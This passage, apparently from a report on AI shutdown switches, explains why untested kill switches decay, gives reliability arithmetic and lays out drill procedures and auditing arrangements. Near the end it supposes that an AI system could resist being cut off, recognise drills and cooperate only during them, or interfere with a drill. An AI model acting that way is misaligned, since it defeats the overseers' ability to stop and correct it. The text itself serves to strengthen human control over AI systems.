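Even a justified order can harm people who had no part in the incident. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Customers can prepare by listing the processes that depend on each model and arranging a replacement. Under the House draft, the department would consider requiring companies to be able to move such work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version might have the same fault, so the backup should be a different system where possible.

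### Why an unused switch decays

A broken shutdown switch looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it, whereas someone usually complains within minutes when a service that people use every day breaks. A relay may stick, a password may expire, staff may install a new rack that the power switch does not control, or the only engineer who knows the procedure may leave.

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, has a simple approximation for this risk. If hidden failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ and someone tests the switch at intervals of $T$, the average probability that it will fail when needed is

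$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

On average, a hidden failure happens halfway between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for half the interval. Suppose there is one hidden failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests

$$P \approx \frac{8{,}760}{2 \times 100{,}000} \approx 4.4\%.$$

Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. The approximation works only while $\lambda T$ is small. Without tests, the switch would have a 35 per cent chance of failing within five years.

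Many organisations may be in that position. Kiteworks, which sells security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro reports that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. That figure combines organisations that have no switch with those that have one but haven't tested it. Still, it is well above the 60 per cent that Kiteworks had forecast.

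The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test checks that the commands work but never actually cuts the power, and therefore misses one fault in ten. If a complete test takes place only every five years,

$$P \approx 0.9 \times 0.37\% + 0.1 \times 21.9\% \approx 2.5\%,$$

where 21.9 per cent is the result for a five-year interval. Nearly all of the risk now comes from faults the monthly test can't find. Doing the complete test every year reduces the total to about 0.8 per cent, which is a much larger gain than doing the partial test every week.

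A test can leave the switch disabled. To avoid stopping production, a technician may bypass the final relay during the test and forget to remove the bypass. If this happened once in 200 tests and nobody noticed until the next test, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk that the switch fails when needed, more than all ordinary failures add under monthly testing. A second person should check after each test that the switch is back in service.

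An operator with two methods of cutting access should not test both on the same day. If the operator tests each method yearly and each has the failure rate above, the average chance that both have failed is about 0.26 per cent when the tests coincide. Testing them six months apart reduces this to 0.16 per cent at no extra cost. Both figures assume, as before, that failures are independent.

Failures in a computer cluster also tend to follow changes, such as new servers or a new login system. The operator should test the cutoff after each important change, even if the monthly test was the day before.

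### A drill from order to verdict

A test checks whether the equipment works, while a drill also includes the people, the order and the evidence. The drill can use an ordinary program in place of the AI system if the program uses the same kinds of accounts and devices, starts other processes and leaves jobs in queues.

1. An organiser sets up the program and adds some hidden channels that the drill team doesn't know about.
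2. Someone with the authority to do so issues a written order by the normal route, without warning and sometimes at night.
3. The person on call checks the order and starts the cut. In some drills, the organiser first disables the usual method so that the team has to use the backup.
4. Another person collects the evidence and gives one of the three verdicts. Anything other than "quiescent" means that the drill has failed.
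5. The team restores access with the proper approvals. Before that, the organiser sends a forged cancellation to find out whether anyone accepts it.

The team should record the time of every step, because a single total can hide the cause of a delay.

| Period | Faults that could make it long |
|---|---|
| From order to receipt | An old telephone number, or no deputy on duty |
| From receipt to first action | Slow identity checks, or doubt about who may decide |
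| From first action to last cut | A missing password, a stuck driver or an unlisted device |
| From last cut to verdict | Missing records, or no independent power meter |
| From approval to normal service | Lost settings, or programs that nobody knew depended on the system |

The last row matters because people who have never restored a system may hesitate to cut it off. The team should also record false trips, since staff who have seen many may ignore a real order.

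The hidden channels give a rough measure of how much the team misses. If the team found eight of the ten channels the organiser planted, it found 80 per cent. If it also found four real channels that were missing from the inventory, there were probably about five in all, with one still open. There could well be more, because the real ones may be harder to find than the planted ones.

A stand-in program can't reveal whether the AI system itself would resist, so at least some drills should use the real system in an isolated environment. The operator should keep the drill schedule where the system can't read it, because a system that could recognise a drill might cooperate only during drills. If the system did interfere with a drill, the House draft might not require the company to report it, because of the exclusion for structured testing. That is a weakness in the draft, since such interference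 would be a valuable warning.

Someone outside the company should judge at least some of the drills. California's September order raised the possibility of an independent organisation continually verifying a kill switch, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for such organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

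Outside auditors may still depend on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The state's experts suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies. This would help, especially if the auditor also chose the date of the drill and which servers to cut off.

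After a failed drill, the team should fix the fault and repeat the drill within days. Until a drill succeeds, the operator should treat the switch as broken and may have to restrict what the AI system can control.
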